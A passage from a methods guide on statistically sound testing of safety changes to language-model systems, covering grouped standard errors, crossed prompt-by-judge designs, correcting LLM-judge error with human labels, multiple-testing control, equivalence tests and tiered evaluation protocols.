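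Kaplan served each base model and its fine-tuned versions side by side for this reason, but some comparisons still crossed server instances. Kaplan warns against treating differences of up to about 3 points in those comparisons as real. By that standard, the chatbot team's entire gain could be noise.

### Grouping related requests

For each request, the team subtracts the new verdict from the old one, which gives 1 for an improvement, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. If several requests are versions of one idea, the team should treat the group as one piece of evidence. Miller's formula does this by adding up the differences within each group before squaring them:

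standard error = √(sum over groups of [sum within the group of (*d* − average *d*)]²)/*n*,

where *d* is the difference for one request and *n* is the total number of requests.

Suppose the chatbot's 400 requests are 100 ideas in four phrasings each. The new prompt improved 18 verdicts and worsened 6. If each change came from a different idea, the standard error would stay close to 1.22 points and *z* close to 2.47. But suppose four ideas improved in all four phrasings, a fifth improved in two, and two others worsened in three each. The standard error is then 2.30 points and *z* is 1.30. The gain is still 3 points, but it is no longer significant because the changes came from seven ideas instead of 24.

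In Kaplan's study, a separate language model wrote six phrasings of most questions. To account for this grouping, the analysis resampled whole questions at random 10,000 times, keeping each question's phrasings together, and recalculated the result each time. Mixed models instead estimate the variation between and within groups directly. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three tests. When the method's assumptions held, the estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which extends Miller's formulas to more than two models, notes that a simple mixed model assumes related items are equally similar in every group, although in practice items in some groups are much more similar than in others. Miller's formula doesn't need that assumption.

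All of these methods work less well with few requests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for rare harm. If a system's true harmful rate were 5%, the same formula would give an interval containing that rate in only about 88% of 100-request tests. If none of the 100 answers is harmful, the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

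The Wilson interval, an older method that standard software includes, runs from 0% to 3.7% in that case. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one for a single small test. For small tests with paired or grouped requests, they found that only Bayesian methods gave reliable intervals. *evalci* automates paired and grouped comparisons and corrects for multiple tests, so the analysis adds little work.

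### Separating two changes with a crossed design

Suppose a team changes its system prompt and its judge between two tests, and the reported failure rate falls from 12% to 7%. To find out how much of the fall comes from the prompt, it can grade the answers from both prompts with both judges:

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Fall due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
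| New judge | 8% | 7% | 1 point |
| Fall due to the judge | 4 points | 2 points | |

This is a crossed, or two-by-two, design. The average effect of the prompt is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points and that of the judge is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points, which together make up the reported fall of 5 points. A team that credited the whole fall to the prompt would overstate the prompt's average effect by a factor of 2.5.

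The average of 2 points is incomplete because the prompt's effect depends on the judge. Changing the prompt adds 3 points under the old judge and 1 under the new one, so the interaction is 3 − 1 = 2 points, as large as the average effect. The team should therefore report the gain under each judge. Changing one component at a time can't settle how much credit the prompt gets, because the prompt is credited with 3 points if it is changed first and 1 if the judge is changed first.

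The table doesn't show which judge is right. The new judge may miss more harmful answers, which would make a real gain look smaller, or the old judge may wrongly flag more harmless answers under the old prompt, which would create a false gain. Human labels can distinguish these explanations.

Detecting an interaction also takes four times as much data as detecting an average effect of the same size. If each cell had its own 400 requests, the standard error would be 1.4 points for the average prompt effect and 2.9 points for the interaction, so neither would be significant here. Having both judges score the same answers reduces the interaction's standard error, because much of the noise cancels out.

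This design takes fewer runs when one of the changes is to the judge, because the team can generate two sets of answers and grade each set with both the old and new judges. If the team changes two parts of the system, such as the prompt and the monitor, it may have to run all four combinations.

Kaplan's results include a much larger interaction. One model was trained on data in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers about seeking resources 1.2 percentage points less often than a model trained on correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A team that tested only one setting would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

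Raj (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision*, used a crossed design to separate the effect of a model from that of the software around it. In the main comparison, which changed both, a small model in an elaborate system scored 4.08 out of 5 and a larger model in a plain chatbot scored 1.23. Raj then tested combinations of model and software, and concluded that the benefits of the software were largely the same for both models. However, only five people rated these combinations, without training to align their standards. The rating criteria also favoured features that only the elaborate system had, a bias that a crossed design doesn't correct.

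### Estimating judge error from human labels

To correct for judge error, people have to label a sample of answers from each version without knowing which version produced them or how the judge classified them. The team then estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for the old and new prompts and applies the inverse formula to each.

These estimates are uncertain, and the interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of one corrected rate as

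[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁]/(*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the fraction of *n* answers that the judge flags as harmful, θ is the corrected rate, *s*₀ is the judge's specificity and *s*₁ is its sensitivity. People have labelled *m*₀ answers as harmless and *m*₁ as harmful. When harm is rare, (1 − θ)² is far larger than θ², so uncertainty about the false-alarm rate usually matters most. The team therefore needs many more labels on harmless answers than on harmful ones, which a random sample provides automatically.

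Suppose the judge reports harmful rates of 8% and 5% on 400 answers from each prompt. People also label 200 further answers from each, chosen at random, and find that the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity for both prompts. The corrected rates are 5.7% and 2.3%, a gain of 3.4 points. The table shows how the interval depends on the method, treating the two sets of answers as independent and assuming that each corrected method finds the same gain:

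| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 3.0 points | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Inverse formula, if the error rates were known exactly | 3.4 points | −0.5 to 7.4 |
| Inverse formula, with error rates from the labels | 3.4 points | −2.2 to 9.0 |
| The 200 human labels per prompt alone | 3.4 points | −0.4 to 7.3 |
| Labels and judge combined (prediction-powered) | 3.4 points | 0.3 to 6.6 |

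Label uncertainty widens the inverse formula's interval by more than 40%, and the human labels alone would do better. The method in the last row, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimated rate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

If the judge flags a larger share of answers in the labelled sample than elsewhere, that sample probably contains unusually many harmful answers, so the formula lowers the estimate. When the judge is poor, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. All these intervals are rough, because the labelled samples would contain only about 12 harmful answers under the old prompt and 5 under the new one.

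Lee and colleagues tested the inverse formula in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few rates. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. For all seven judges tested on those votes, the same number of human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. On an easier test, one judge was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

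Fiedler compared the methods on the two models whose order the judges had reversed. In mathematics, where the true difference was 0.3 points, the prediction-powered estimates were within about 1.2 points of it and their intervals included it. In biology, they ranked the right model first but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of the intervals excluded the true difference. The judges were barely better than chance on one model's biology answers, and no method fully corrected for that.

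Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each version, and the difference between the two versions with its interval. The team can't use the same correction for both versions if the difference is large, but a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. In mathematics, the interval for this difference included zero, but a shared correction produced a significant false deficit of 8.9 points with one judge.

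The inverse formula still works if the labelled set has a different share of harmful answers from the test set, for instance because the team deliberately collected harmful examples, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labels from a representative sample of each version's answers.

A team can also test a judge before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides free software from the research organisation RAND that tests a judge on cases where it may grade unreliably. For a team about to replace its judge, Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 verdicts on fixed answers. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the team shouldn't use the new judge. If the ranking of the answers has changed, the team has to regrade the old answers. If only the scale has shifted, it can adjust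 the old scores.

### Confirming the result and limiting the number of tests

Once the team has chosen a prompt, it should test that prompt on requests that nobody used to write or select it. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful training lowered one score by about 18 points. The effect was real, but it was only 12 points on new questions. The team should report only the gain from the confirmation test, and plan that test to detect a smaller gain than the one it first saw.

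A team that checks ten categories of harm has ten chances of a false gain. The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in advance. If several outcomes matter equally, the team can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The team ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 5% × *k*/*m*. It then reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

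Zhang and Yang applied this to the eleven main results of their study of judge updates. One result, that the new Gemma judge was stricter on a set of test proposals, had a p-value of about 0.045. It would have counted as significant alone, but as one of eleven results it needed at least nine others with p-values as small. It did not meet that requirement, and the effect was also much smaller on a broader set of proposals.

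Preregistration means recording the outcome, sample size, exclusions and analysis before seeing the results. It prevents a team from trying several analyses and reporting the best, and it shows readers which results the team had planned. Zhang and Yang preregistered in six stages, fixing the prompts, code and analysis for each stage before collecting any of that stage's scores. They also logged 17 later amendments, so a preregistered plan can still change if the changes are visible. A dated page in a shared document would be enough to preregister a prompt swap.

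### Showing that safety did not get worse

Teams often swap a component to save money or reduce refusals, and then need to show that the system is still as safe. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real one. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, for example, could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

In an equivalence test, the team first sets a margin, the largest difference it would accept. It then assumes the true difference is at least that large unless the data show it is smaller. For a test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie within the margin on both sides. If the team only wants to rule out a loss larger than the margin, only the unfavourable end of the interval has to lie within it, and the test is called a non-inferiority test.

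Suppose a shorter system prompt produces harmful responses at the same rate as the old one on 400 requests, and the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to +2.0 points, so the team can rule out a loss of more than about 2 points, but not a loss of 1 point. If the prompts are in fact equally safe and their verdicts differ on 6% of requests, the team needs about 930 requests for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss, and about 3,700 for the same chance of ruling out a 1-point loss.

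The team has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, or it can choose one that the data satisfy. The claim of equivalence also covers only the conditions tested. For example, Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful data would have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin with reasoning on, since its 95% interval ran from −3.2 to +1.4, but the same model lost 30 points with reasoning off.

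### Three versions of the protocol

Few swaps need every step. The tables describe a cheap, a moderate and a strong version, with the most that each can support if the result is favourable. For a system prompt:

| Version | What the team does | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Runs 400 requests under both prompts, interleaved, and once more under the old prompt as a control. One judge grades everything, and a person reads the answers whose verdicts differ. | This judge found fewer harmful answers under the new prompt, on requests like these. |
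| Moderate | Runs a pilot, then tests the chosen prompt on about 1,200 unseen requests. Two judges grade both sets of answers, and people label 200 answers from each. | The new prompt lowers the rate of harmful answers for this model on requests like these, by an amount within a stated interval. |
| Strong | Preregisters the test, randomly assigns live conversations to the two prompts, labels enough answers from each, and sets a margin for refusals of harmless requests. A separate team repeats the test. | The new prompt made the deployed chatbot safer for its users during the test, without an unacceptable rise in refusals, and the gain survived replication in size as well as direction. |

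The 1,200 requests in the moderate version are enough to detect a 2-point gain in most cases, which allows for the gain being somewhat smaller than the original 3 points.

When the changed component is a reward model, the new round of training also has to be run with the old reward model. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the new reward model with the effect of more training. For the same reason, Kaplan compared models trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct advice. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the one trained on correct advice 79%, and the one trained only on harmful advice 62%. Comparing only the original model with the one trained on harmful advice would have made the harmful content look responsible for the whole 25-point drop. Training on correct advice also produced a drop of about 8 points, though that could be chance.

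| Version | What the team does | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Trains one model with each reward model, from the same starting point, and tests both as in the cheap prompt version. | One trained model is safer than the other on this test. The reward model may not be the reason. |
| Moderate | Trains five models with each reward model, fixes the stopping point in advance, and treats each trained model as one result. | Training with this particular reward model produces safer models from this starting point. |
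| Strong | Collects new labels and rebuilds each reward model several times, trains models from more than one starting point, and confirms the result on unseen tests with human labels. | The method of building the reward model improves safety across the starting points tested. |

With five trained models per version, the moderate design can reliably detect a gain of about 3 points if results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. In the strong design, each rebuilt reward model counts as one independent result.

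### Whether full replication costs too much

Even a developer that changes its system every week should be able to test each prompt change, because the smaller version of the experiment needs 1,200 answers and verdicts. The control and the interleaving don't require writing any new requests. A second judge requires only more grading, and Messing's projections suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first few extra judges and prompt wordings. The developer needs to run the larger confirmation experiment only on the version it has chosen.

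Repeated training is often too expensive for testing reward models. If training varies by 5 points between runs, a 3-point claim needs 44 trained models per version, and few teams will pay for that. A crossed design can reduce the cost when several components are waiting for a test. Three components, each old or new, give eight combinations. If the team trains one model for each combination, it can estimate every component's average effect from all eight models, by comparing the four that have the new version with the four that have the old one. Three separate experiments of the same size would need 24 models. The crossed design helps most when the components don't interact much, because eight models can't measure interactions precisely.

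If a model trained with a new reward model is clearly safer than the old model on a large unseen test, a team can reasonably release it without proving that the reward model caused the improvement. Users will receive that particular model, so they benefit even if the gain came from a lucky training run. Evidence that the reward model caused the gain matters when the team wants to reuse it, drop an older safeguard because of it, or recommend it to others. A single training run is not enough for those decisions, because they depend on the reward model working again.
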